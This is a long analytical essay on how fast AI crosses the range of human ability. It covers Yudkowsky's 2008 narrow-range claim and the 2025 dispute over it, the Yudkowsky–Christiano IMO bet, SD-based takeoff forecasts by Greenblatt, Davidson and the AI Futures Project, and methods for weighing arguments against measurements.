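| Uneven skills | Slowly at first, perhaps with a sudden finish | Strong in programming contests; a few weak skills still hold agents back |
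| Wide range among people | No at a steady pace, yes if scaling up is cheap | Mixed: scaling works, but each equal gain costs many times more |
| People choose close contests | No prediction | Explains part of the slow record, but AI also crossed quickly on some chosen tests |
| Models imitate human text | Yes, if the system can learn from reliable feedback | No overall slowdown, but faster progress where computers can score the work |
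| Knowledge replaces reasoning | Yes, if developers can improve reasoning directly | Agents learn less than people do from long work on one problem |
| People differ mainly in training | Yes, where practice is cheap and fast | Strong in board games, weaker in driving |

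## The 2025 dispute over whether the claim had been refuted

In 2025 Yudkowsky gave up part of the narrow-range argument. A user on X had called the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein "completely wrong", and said this was the biggest lesson of the last few years. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he also pointed out that he had won a bet on the subject, and that the distance was less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey, or about five years. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

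### What Yudkowsky took back

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discussed the reply on LessWrong. He had long considered the claim the most obvious way Yudkowsky and his circle had been wrong about AI, and he complained that they had never publicly faced up to it. This confused another forum member, who read the 2008 essay as being about how much more intelligent than Einstein a mind could be and thought recent AI progress had no bearing on that. Shlegeris agreed that he had been sloppy. He had taken Yudkowsky to be admitting a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it is to get from one level to another, and he did not dispute what the essay itself said.

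Yudkowsky then told him there was nothing to take back. He wrote that the mistake really was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't thought either of them was talking about the room for intelligence above Einstein.

He had made a similar admission in an interview soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, when he said that AI was staying in a "weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He blamed a bias in his own thinking. An AI with every human ability is easier to imagine than one with only some of them, so he hadn't thought enough about the stage in between.

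### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

Yudkowsky didn't name the bet he had won, but he almost certainly meant one with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a more gradual takeoff. The two had argued about takeoff in November 2021, and Christiano wrote up their forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). They bet on whether an AI built before the contest could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave this a probability of less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.

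They bet for credit as forecasters, which Christiano measured in bits. One bit means that the winner gave the outcome twice the probability that the loser did. For a gold medal, Yudkowsky would earn

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit.

If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

In July 2025 OpenAI reported the same gold-medal score as Google. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, according to the programmer Simon Willison in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison reports OpenAI's statement that its model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Christiano confirmed the outcome, and a prediction market on the question paid those who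 had bet on gold.

Christiano had also forecast a less than 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any of the four years. Under his rule, the hardest problem was usually problem 6, so the 2025 results don't count against that forecast.

One bit is a small update that would lead a reader who had trusted the two men equally to give Yudkowsky two thirds of the weight. Christiano first suggested an update of this size, but then decided that updating very little would also be reasonable, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question. One commenter would have increased Yudkowsky's weight by only about 5%.

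Other people did better than either man. A commenter who gave 30% in advance scored about 0.9 bits more than Yudkowsky, nearly as large a lead as Yudkowsky had over Christiano. Early in 2022 the prediction market stood at 58%, until one bettor pushed it down to 40%. Another commenter thought most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, because he would have liked Yudkowsky to hold the more contrarian view. If many people with different theories expected a gold medal, the medal is weak evidence for any one of those theories.

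The bet also set no starting point, so its result is weak evidence of how long AI took to cross the range. Yudkowsky would have won whether AI matched a weak maths student in 2010 and won gold in 2025, or did both in the same week of 2025. The result does suggest that AI moved through the upper part of the range faster than Christiano expected. He had given about a 20% chance to a bronze or silver medal and said in advance that neither would earn Yudkowsky any credit.

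Christiano also wrote down beforehand how losing would change his views. He would raise his probability of a hard (very sudden) takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a gold medal would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort than on gradual scaling. He didn't think the medal would reveal much about "deep facts about intelligence". Few people had invested in programs that prove theorems, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and a sudden rise in effort could produce fast progress, as it had in Go with AlphaGo.

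The two men had looked for bets closer to their disagreement. Yudkowsky named several events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or someone spending $10 trillion to train one AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth, but terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the end of the world were hard to find. By the time the Olympiad market paid out, one commenter had lost track of which theories were behind the bet.

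The 2025 IMO results should also be judged against how much AI had already improved. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the contest, tries to separate results that would generate hype from those that would be informative, and warns that the baseline was already high. Gold in 2025 was a much bigger surprise to someone forecasting in 2021 than to someone who had seen AI reach the silver standard in 2024.

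### Refuted: "weeks or hours"

People who think events have refuted the claim usually go back to a debate about AI takeoff that Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson held on their blog in late 2008, which MIRI republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). On December 1st, Yudkowsky predicted that AI would "go FOOM", and he defined fast as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". He expected the resulting AI to be far smarter than anything else around and able to quickly deliver technology that would take people decades. He ruled out "a little Einstein". If AI gets from modest ability to far beyond Einstein in weeks, it can't spend years between the village idiot and Einstein.

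Yudkowsky's later posts in the same debate are less strict. On December 10th, Hanson summarised the claim as an AI growing "within roughly a week" from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, which he took to mean growth by about twenty factors of ten. Yudkowsky answered that it might take "some number of years" to push the AI up to a critical point, and that growth would be very fast only after that. The next day he wrote that his argument didn't require a week and would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. He placed the critical point at or "probably considerably before" a mind slightly beyond the human level. An AI could therefore spend years in the lower part of the human range, start improving itself near the top, and still fit his prediction.

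But people close to him heard the stronger claim. In the 2025 discussion, someone who had worked at MIRI remembered it as saying that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity in a few days, weeks or months. This person thought many of the predictions people around MIRI made at the time depended on it. *Foom & Doom 1* also describes the older scenario as a jump from "unimpressive" to superintelligence in "days, weeks, maybe months", with very little computing power. Another participant recalled Alexander's picture of a hard takeoff, in which an AI is as smart as a cow on January 1st and has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, by February 1st.

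If AI had gone from the village idiot's level to Einstein's in general intellectual work within a few weeks, the people who say "refuted" would have been proved wrong. Yudkowsky stated the timescale in advance, but he didn't say which AI systems or tasks would mark the two ends of the range. After GPT-4 came out, a forum member suggested some markers. If GPT-2, from 2019, was roughly at the chimp's level and GPT-4 was above the village idiot's, AI had covered the distance between them in about four years. The drawing shows Einstein much closer to the idiot than the idiot is to the chimp, so an AI at Einstein's level should follow within a year. The forum member thought this very unlikely, and no such AI had appeared by the spring of 2024.

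The dates depend on which model counts as a village idiot. One person objected that GPT-4 was far below that level at most things a village idiot uses a brain for, such as planning over a long period while moving a body through a complicated space. The reply was that this is like judging a dolphin by how well it climbs trees. Yudkowsky chose GPT-4o or o1 as the starting point after seeing how slow progress had been, and this moves the start more than a year later. Even from that start, about two years had passed by late 2026, when METR rated the best model only borderline at designing AI evaluations. So the version of the claim that specified weeks or hours has failed for language models.

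### Not refuted: 7% of what?

Five years can still look short. Yudkowsky didn't say which five he meant, but counting back from 2025 gives 2020, the year GPT-3 came out. If AI reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, as he also suggested, then by mid-2025 it had spent about one year in the range between the village idiot and Einstein, or 1.3% of its history. AI hadn't clearly reached Einstein's level by then, so both figures are minimums for the full crossing.

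Whether five years is a small distance depends on what one divides it by.

| Five years compared with | Result |
|---|---|
| AI's 75-year history | 7% as long |
| The 49-year crossing in chess | 10% as long |
| The four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 1.25 times as long |
| The two-year takeoff that Yudkowsky allowed for in 2008 | 2.5 times as long |
| One week | 260 times as long |

The comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-4 is closest to the 2008 drawing, but it is also the least certain because it depends on deciding which model corresponds to a chimp. The 75-year figure avoids that problem but includes decades in which researchers had very little computing power. If the total computing power used for AI had grown 4.5-fold a year, like the training compute of leading models, the last five years would account for about 99.95% of all the computing power ever used, and the crossing would have taken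 up nearly all of the work by that measure.

Yudkowsky had used a very large denominator before. In 2008 he said that a week sounds short to a human but is 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals, a unit of time from fundamental physics. Hanson said he felt like the woman in the Monty Python sketch who agrees to give up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is. Yudkowsky also counted time in computer operations. A processor running at two billion steps a second takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and he called this whole range "a narrow window". These comparisons are a reason to doubt that AI must develop at a pace people find natural, but they don't favour a week over a century.

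For people who have to prepare for AI, the number of years matters more than the share of AI's history those years make up. Hanson made this point about the two-year takeoff, arguing that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unprecedented. Developers have openly sold their models since GPT-3, so people have had time to study them and correct some of their faults.

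A crossing that took decades would count against the view that the claim survives. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander had already summarised Yudkowsky's position as a few hours to a few years, depending on where one starts counting, but not decades. One participant in the 2025 discussion allowed more time, and would call the curve close to vertical even if getting past Einstein took another AI winter (a period when funding and interest collapse), two theoretical breakthroughs and ten more years. A forecast that allows anything from hours to a decade or more is hard to refute and gives little guidance to anyone planning for the next five years. Before the results came in, nobody seems to have proposed testing the claim by the share of AI's history that the crossing took.

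### Not yet tested: the wrong kind of AI

Some participants thought evidence from language models couldn't refute the claim. In their view, a model that learns from human text may seem like a village idiot but work differently, so the pace at which these models improved would be little evidence of how an AI with people's general abilities would progress. One participant still expected progress to match the 2008 chart once developers built such an AI.

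Another participant made a similar argument from economics. In Christiano's gradual takeoff, the world economy grows very fast before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful. This participant could see no effect of AI on world output in 2025, and argued that takeoff in Christiano's sense hadn't started, so nobody could yet say whether it would be slow. Someone else thought takeoff had begun, since AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first participant replied that if so, it had begun in a world that AI had barely changed, which Christiano would call a fast takeoff.

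Current models may well be the wrong kind of AI, but anyone who for that reason dismisses their years in the human range as evidence against the narrow-range argument must also dismiss their gold medals as evidence for it. In his reply on X, Yudkowsky cited both the bet and the year models reached the village idiot's level, so he at least treated current models as relevant.

If an AI that everyone had already accepted as general crossed the gap slowly, that would count against this position. But the participants didn't agree on how to recognise a general AI, and one of them pressed Yudkowsky to explain why he would say current programs even appear to be at the village idiot's level. The closest he came to giving a test in 2008 was his remark that an AI able to write its own textbooks on AI theory would certainly be able to improve its whole design. He didn't say how original the textbooks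 had to be, and a language model can already write an ordinary one.

One defender of the 2008 essay tried to identify predictions that could fail. The best and second-best models of 2025 shared most of their design and differed by tweaks, which is how Yudkowsky had described Einstein and the village idiot. This supports his claim about design, but it also shows that models with similar designs can differ a lot in ability, as Grace argued about people. The defender also thought the essay implied that the chips, energy and time used for the best models of 2025 would be enough to train and run a superintelligence, without help from superhuman engineers. People who extrapolate from scaling trends would expect to need far more computing power. The prediction will have failed if developers build the first superintelligence with a thousand times the resources used for the best 2025 models and nobody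 finds a way to do it with less.

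## How forecasting models turn differences between people into a speed of progress

Recent forecasts replace Yudkowsky's line with an estimate of how many standard deviations AI climbs in the human ranking each time effective compute grows tenfold. Forecasters assume AI will keep climbing at a similar rate after it passes the best person. They mainly want to know what will happen once AI can do AI research by itself, when progress might speed up so much that past dates would be a poor guide.

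### Effective compute

Effective compute counts more efficient training methods as extra hardware:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain.

Forecasters usually measure its growth in tenfold increases, because these add up where the raw factors multiply.

The efficiency gain is very hard to measure. A newsletter from Epoch AI gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. Training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year, so that range means 1 to 2.4 tenfold increases in effective compute a year. A single number may not be enough to describe the gain, because it may depend on the size of the training run. In an experiment the newsletter cites, the Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger.

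Some of this error cancels out. Suppose AI gains 1.2 SD in a year. The gain per tenfold increase in effective compute is 1.2 SD if effective compute grew tenfold that year, and 0.6 SD if it grew a hundredfold. Either way, another year of the same growth should add 1.2 SD. The error matters when a forecaster predicts future effective compute without assuming that past growth will continue.

### Where 1.2 SD comes from

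In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt considers the first year after AI fully automates research at an AI company. His median forecast is that better algorithms would multiply effective compute by a million in that year, or six tenfold increases. He guesses that each tenfold increase would let the company run three times as many copies of its AI at 1.25 times the speed, and would make each copy about 1.2 SD better within a given profession. He says that 1.2 sounds more precise than it is, and that he means a bit above 1 SD "with huge error bars".

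Greenblatt's main evidence is language models' rise in human rankings. He converted GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's exam percentiles to SDs using a normal curve. For example, a model that rises from the 40th percentile to the 83rd goes from 0.25 SD below the mean to 0.95 above it, a gain of 1.2 SD. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were 0.5 SD on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE (an exam for graduate school), 1.2 on the LSAT and 1.9 on a calculus exam, for an average of 1.2. He thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, so the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute is between 0.8 and 1.2 SD.

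Greenblatt found a similar pattern in three OpenAI models, o1-preview, o1 and o3. Each new model was about 1 SD better than the last at competitive programming and at a mathematics contest for American high schools. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt thinks o1 probably used about ten times as much as o1-preview.

A reader objected that these multiples cover only reinforcement learning, which was a small part of the earlier models' training. If o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as the rest of its training, total training compute only doubled between o1-preview and o3. A gain of 2 SD from one doubling would be a far higher rate than 1 SD per tenfold increase. Greenblatt replied that the error is probably small, since reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement on this kind of problem.

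Two other methods gave him higher numbers. One starts from the correlation between brain size and IQ, as Grace's rough calculation did. If 1 SD of brain volume is about 12%, a brain ten times as large is 20 SD larger, which corresponds to 6 SD of IQ at a correlation of 0.3. The estimate falls to 3 SD if developers split a tenfold increase in compute evenly between a larger network and more data. With the correlation of 0.24 that Pietschnig and colleagues found, the two estimates would be 4.9 and 2.4 SD.

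The other method uses AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned without human games. Between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, it went from roughly the thousandth-best human player to somewhat better than the best. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SD, which is more than 4 SD per tenfold increase in training. But comparing two moments in a single run can make progress look faster than it is, and he notes that Go programs moved through the human range more slowly than this. He gives more weight to the language models.

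He later clarified that the 1.2 SD applies to the period after AI has automated AI research, so he did not intend it for forecasting the next two years. His estimates for progress at the current level of ability are "probably substantially lower".

### Ranks and standard deviations

Greenblatt also considered a version based on rank, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank in a profession by a factor of 20, for instance from 2,000th to 100th. The two versions differ because an extra SD improves a rank by a larger factor when the starting rank is higher. The ranks below are for a profession of 2 million people whose ability follows a normal curve.

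| SD above the median | Rank | Improvement in rank from the last SD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | |
| 1 | 317,000 | 3 times |
| 2 | 45,500 | 7 times |
| 3 | 2,700 | 17 times |
| 4 | 63 | 43 times |
| 5 | Best in about two such professions | 110 times |
| 6 | Best in about 500 such professions | 290 times |

Suppose an AI starts at 2 SD, or rank 45,500, in a profession whose best person is at about 4.9 SD. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 SD, the AI needs 2.4 such increases to catch up with the best person. If each one improves its rank by a factor of 20, it needs 3.6. Greenblatt estimates that effective compute is currently growing by a factor of about 15 a year, so catching up would take about two years by the SD method and three by the rank method.

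He suspects that the rank method is more accurate around the level of the top people, because the SD method predicts faster progress there than history suggests. Above that level, he prefers the SD method. He thinks the best Go program that developers could build today would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths, and that its effective compute might be 3 to 8 tenfold increases above that of the first program to beat the best human. Reaching that level takes about seven tenfold increases under the rank method and fewer than three under the SD method, assuming a million players on each Earth.

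With six tenfold increases, an AI gains 7.2 SD. Greenblatt assumes it starts slightly below the best human researchers, so it ends about 6 SD above them and 11 SD above the median. He thinks human variation probably ends at around 7 to 9 SD. The last few SDs are therefore beyond any possible person, and he has to assume that whatever makes people differ keeps growing along the same curve.

Another of his methods skips effective compute and uses the time AI takes to get from the level of the median employee of an AI company to that of the best few researchers, a gap of perhaps 3 SD. Suppose this takes two years at the ordinary pace. If automated research then fits five years of ordinary progress into one, AI should cover the same distance another 2.5 times in that year and gain 7.5 SD. If closing the gap had taken five years, the method would predict a gain of only 3 SD. Slower progress across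 this gap would give people more time to prepare and would also be a reason to expect slower progress afterwards.

### From time horizons to SDs per year

One reader of the post estimated progress per calendar year from a virology test that ranks models among human experts. GPT-4 Turbo was at the 43rd percentile and o3, released in April 2025, was at the 94th, a rise of 1.7 SD. The reader dated GPT-4 Turbo to June 2023 and got about 0.9 SD a year. But OpenAI released it in November 2023, which gives about 1.2 SD a year.

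Few tests publish human percentiles, so it would be useful to convert METR's time horizons into SDs too. In the same discussion, a commenter offered a self-described wild guess that one doubling of the horizon equals about 0.7 SD among software engineers. If the horizon doubles every seven months, AI would gain 1.2 SD a year (0.7 × 12/7). But horizons have since grown faster. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. With a doubling time of four months, the same guess gives 2.1 SD a year.

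The time AI would need to gain 3 standard deviations, roughly the gap between a median professional and the best in a thousand, depends on both numbers.

| SD gained per doubling | Doubling every 7 months | Every 5.5 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 0.7 | 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 1.4 | 1.3 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |

METR measures the doubling time, but nobody has measured the 0.7 SD per doubling. The virology results suggest a lower value. They show a gain of 0.9 to 1.2 SD a year, and METR's time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or 2.8 times a year, which gives 0.3 to 0.4 SD per doubling. This is a weak check because virology is a different field, but the lower value moves the answer to the top row of the table.

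The guess also implies that an engineer 3 SD above the median can handle tasks about twenty times as long as the median engineer can (2^(3/0.7) ≈ 20). It isn't clear what that would mean, because people can usually finish a long project given enough time. According to the comment itself, the conversion may not be meaningful, since AI's mix of skills is so different from a professional's. If some doublings are harder than others, as Fithian found, no single number of SDs per doubling can be right for all of them.

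The AI Futures Project has started to rely less on horizons. In August 2026, it added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI currently doubles their speed, that AI will be able to replace them when it makes them around twenty times as fast, and that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months. Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. This method needs no conversion into SDs, but it does need an accurate estimate of the speedup, which programmers tend to overestimate.

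### Research taste

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives a more detailed account of what happens after AI takes over coding. In its current model, *AI Futures Model* (2025), a company with unlimited automated programmers would soon run short of computing power for experiments. Its progress would then depend mostly on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

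The model gives the median researcher at a leading AI company a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3 SD higher, a taste of 3.7. The better researcher therefore gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. For someone *z* SD above the median, taste is

3.7^(*z*/3).

In the model, AI's *z* rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute. The forecasters estimated that amount from how quickly AI has moved through the human range on various measures. At the model's median settings, it is about 1.3 SD, close to Greenblatt's 1.2.

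Better taste speeds up research, which produces better algorithms and so even better taste, but new ideas also become harder to find. In the median case, progress from taste alone would gradually slow down. Each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by about 19% but makes further progress about 24% harder, so the next doubling takes about 5% longer. After about four doublings of efficiency, taste has doubled and the next doubling of efficiency takes about 20% longer than the first.

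In 38% of the model's simulations, however, improvements in taste alone are enough to make each doubling faster than the last. In 17%, the acceleration is at least as strong as it was in *AI 2027*. The full model also includes growth in computing power, which makes takeoff faster than it would be from taste alone.

### Nine standard deviations

One of the model's milestones is a "superintelligent AI researcher", which is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as the best researcher is ahead of the median one. If the best researcher is 3 SD above the median, the milestone is at 9 SD. A researcher who had discussed the model with its developers pointed out that the formula then gives a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. He had no idea whether someone 9 SD above the median could find research ideas fifty times better.

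The model's defenders replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so growth is slower in practice than the formula implies, and that the formula is a good approximation only around the human range. As evidence for that range, they cited a survey of twelve people about how much better top researchers' taste is. If the formula is right, each SD should bring the same proportional improvement anywhere in the range, so the improvement per SD should be the same from the 90th percentile to the top as from the median to the top. In the survey, the ratio of the first to the second was 1.01 if the top means the best of 1,000 researchers, and 0.95 if it means the best of 100. Both are close to 1, although the defenders advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

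Even a much better survey would leave the value at 9 SD very uncertain. The formula assumes that taste rises by the same proportion with each SD, which gives 50 at 9 SD. If taste instead rose by the same amount with each SD, a straight line through 1 at the median and 3.7 at 3 SD would give only about 9. The two curves are much closer within the human range. For a researcher at the 90th percentile, the formula gives a taste of about 1.7 and the straight line about 2.2, a difference too small for twelve people's opinions to detect reliably.

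Taste may also depend more on experience than on general ability. Another participant argued that researchers develop taste by seeing how experiments turn out, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, an AI would have to run many experiments to keep its taste current, however capable it was, and the shortage of computing power for experiments would limit its taste as well.

### Four times or 2.2 times

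Tom Davidson, who studies takeoff at Forethought, instead asks how many extra researchers of ordinary ability would speed up progress as much as a small improvement in each researcher's ability. In his example, making researchers 1 SD better has the same effect as tripling their number, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. He then assumes that each further SD speeds up progress by another factor of 1.5. He accepts that no number of average people could replace a genius, but for his method he only needs the proportional gain from each SD to stay the same.

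His median settings, based on data about how much more productive better models are today, imply that a tenfold increase in effective training compute makes research four times as fast. He checked this by combining Greenblatt's estimate with a survey of AI researchers conducted for *AI 2027*, and got a speedup of about 1.5 times. A reader noticed that he had used the wrong survey answer, which was that replacing a real laboratory's staff with top researchers would speed up progress 2.5 times. The right comparison was between a laboratory of median researchers and one of top researchers, which gives 6.25 times. If a tenfold increase in compute takes AI about 44% of the way from median to top, progress speeds up by 6.25^0.44, or 2.2 times.

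Some of the remaining difference arises because Greenblatt assumes that part of each tenfold increase goes into more copies and higher speed. Putting all of it into ability would raise his figure of 2.2. Davidson thought he might have given ability too much weight, but he also doubted the lower figure because it implied that a company would gain more from running twice as many copies of its AI than from doubling the effective compute used to train it, which seemed wrong to him.

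The difference between 4 and 2.2 compounds. Over the six tenfold increases in Greenblatt's forecast, a factor of 4 per increase would make research about 4,100 times as fast, while a factor of 2.2 would make it about 110 times as fast. The AI Futures model's median settings give a factor of about 1.8 for taste alone. All three factors rely on people's estimates of how much better top researchers are or on the productivity of current models, and none comes from observing an AI that does research better than people.

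### Extending the slope

These models are consistent with Grace's view that forecasters should measure how fast AI moves through the human range. None of them assumes that AI will cross that range quickly because human brains are similar. A wide human range is not a problem for them, because their unit is the spread among people. They also include the idea, from Yudkowsky's side, that ability can rise far above the best person's as better AI speeds up the research that improves it. The slope is a rough measurement, but extending it to 9 or 11 SD depends on argument.

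Chess provides some support for the extension. On the Swedish rating list, chess programs gained about 50 points a year before they passed the best humans in 2006, and about 42 a year from then until 2022, so progress hardly slowed. But a chess game produces a result within minutes, while an AI researcher has to wait for experiments that need scarce computing power.

Davidson discussed a reason to expect larger gains above the human range. An AI smarter than everyone before it should find many ideas that are easy for it and that nobody else could have had. He suggested looking for this effect by comparing the best researcher with the tenth best, since the best should already benefit from it. Greenblatt notes that the best researchers at AI companies are much better than the median, so returns shouldn't diminish immediately. But he thinks they could fall sharply just beyond the human range,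 even if nothing within that range suggests it.

Researchers have begun to test AI's research taste directly, with mixed results. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes a test that ranks papers by how quickly they gather citations, which can reflect fashion as well as quality. By contrast, AI Futures Project reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers.

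The P-Zero results led Lifland to add about a tenth to his estimate of how fast AI's taste improves, and to raise the top researcher's taste from 3.7 to 4. If the model's other settings stay at their December values, each doubling of research speed would now take about 7% longer than the last, instead of 20%. Kokotajlo and his colleague Brendan Halstead use higher estimates of how fast taste improves. With their numbers in the same calculation, each doubling would take about a tenth less time than the last, so progress would accelerate. The August update also makes the model simulate the training runs that a company needs before it can benefit from better algorithms, which reduces the chance of a very fast takeoff.

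## How to weigh an argument against measurements that contradict it

Few people doubt that human brains are nearly alike or that chess programs improved slowly, but it is hard to decide how much each fact should change a forecast for an AI that can do most mental work. Philosophers, psychologists and charity researchers have proposed rules for weighing conflicting evidence, and each rule has a weakness that matters for this forecast.

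### Whether the data measure the thing being forecast

AI Impacts, which collected many of the slow crossings of the human range, warns that they are less informative if machines start improving in a substantially different way, such as by redesigning themselves. It also suggests that training may affect general intelligence less than chess skill. If so, practice explains much of the wide range in chess skill, and the range in general intelligence could be narrower.

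Yudkowsky made a broader version of this point in his 2008 debate with Hanson, arguing that we should expect a trend to continue only while its causes stay the same. His example was Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which depends on human engineers thinking at human speed. He wouldn't have bet against extending the curve from 2008 to 2015, but extending it past the arrival of minds that think a million times as fast assumes that the engineers' speed has no effect on the trend.

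The records from games differ from the forecast in at least three ways. Each covers a single task, computing power grew more slowly then than it does now, and people wrote most of the programs by hand. A forecaster can roughly correct for the slower growth by counting doublings of computing power instead of years, but the other two differences are harder to correct for.

The weakness of this rule is that people can always find a reason to dismiss data they dislike, because past data never measure exactly what they want to forecast. To guard against this, they should explain why a difference between the data and the forecast would make the crossing faster or slower, and apply the same standard to evidence that supports their own view. Anyone who dismisses chess because it is one narrow task should also dismiss ImageNet, another narrow task, where the crossing was quick.

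### Counting the steps

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, describes how a long chain of reasoning can go wrong. One of its examples is Hanson's case for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them). Hanson listed ten propositions and thought each was 50–80% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is between about 0.1% and 11%. But if the correct probability for just one of them were 1 in 100,000, the result would be at least 50,000 times too high. Leaving out an eleventh condition that was equally unlikely would make the result too high by a similar factor.

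Counting steps can also make a good argument look bad. A critic who splits one claim into ten parts, gives each an 80% chance and multiplies them will get 11%, however strong the original claim was. If one part of an argument is true, the others are often more likely to be true, so multiplying their separate chances can give too low a number.

The four steps of the narrow-range argument, at 80% each, gave a 41% chance that the whole argument works. But predicting a slow crossing from the history of games also takes several steps. General AI has to resemble game programs in the ways that matter, effort has to grow about as slowly as it did for them, and no new method can shorten the crossing. At 80% each, the chance that all three are true is 51%. The two results don't have to add up to 100%, because both arguments could fail. For example, the crossing might take AI three years, for reasons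 neither side considered.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Someone can check every step of an argument and still miss a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discussed this problem when some people feared that a new particle collider, the Large Hadron Collider, might destroy the Earth. If a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, that is the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the argument being sound. Then

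P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Serious flaws in papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. They also discuss a safety calculation, done for an earlier collider, with about 30 steps. Even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far above the risk the calculation was meant to rule out.

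They point out that this correction matters much less when the original probability is moderate. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would lower a 95% forecast only to about 94.9%. But the narrow-range argument is much more likely to be flawed than a good physics paper. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has a 95% chance of crossing the human range within a year if the argument is sound, and a 10% chance otherwise. If she gives the argument a 41% chance of being sound, her forecast should be

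0.95 × 0.41 + 0.10 × 0.59 ≈ 0.45.

Her forecast falls from 95% to 45% even though she hasn't found a specific mistake in the argument. The 10% has to come from other evidence, such as past crossings, so the measurements affect her forecast even if she finds it persuasive.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes a similar point with an imaginary election model that gives one candidate more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning. The chance of a programming error is far higher than one in a billion, so we should be less confident than the model's figure implies. Alexander argues that any doubt about the model should move us back towards even odds, because we needed the model to move us away from them, even if an error could just as easily have made its figure too low.

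He adds that if we trust an argument only 99%, it can make something at most a hundred times less likely, however small a probability it implies. At 41% trust, the narrow-range argument can divide the probability of a slow crossing by at most 1.7 (1/0.59).

Some commenters on *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* worried that people would use this reasoning to raise the probability of claims that have no evidence. Another said, I think correctly, that doubting an argument should move us towards what we would otherwise believe, which may be even more extreme than the argument's conclusion. Someone who expects AI to speed up its own development has a separate reason to predict that it will cross the human range quickly, so doubting the argument from brain similarity shouldn't change her forecast much.

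### Which past cases to compare with

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team writing a textbook on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. Kahneman writes in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that after about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, about similar teams. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He rated Kahneman's team as slightly below average. Fox knew this when he made his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everyone else's. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

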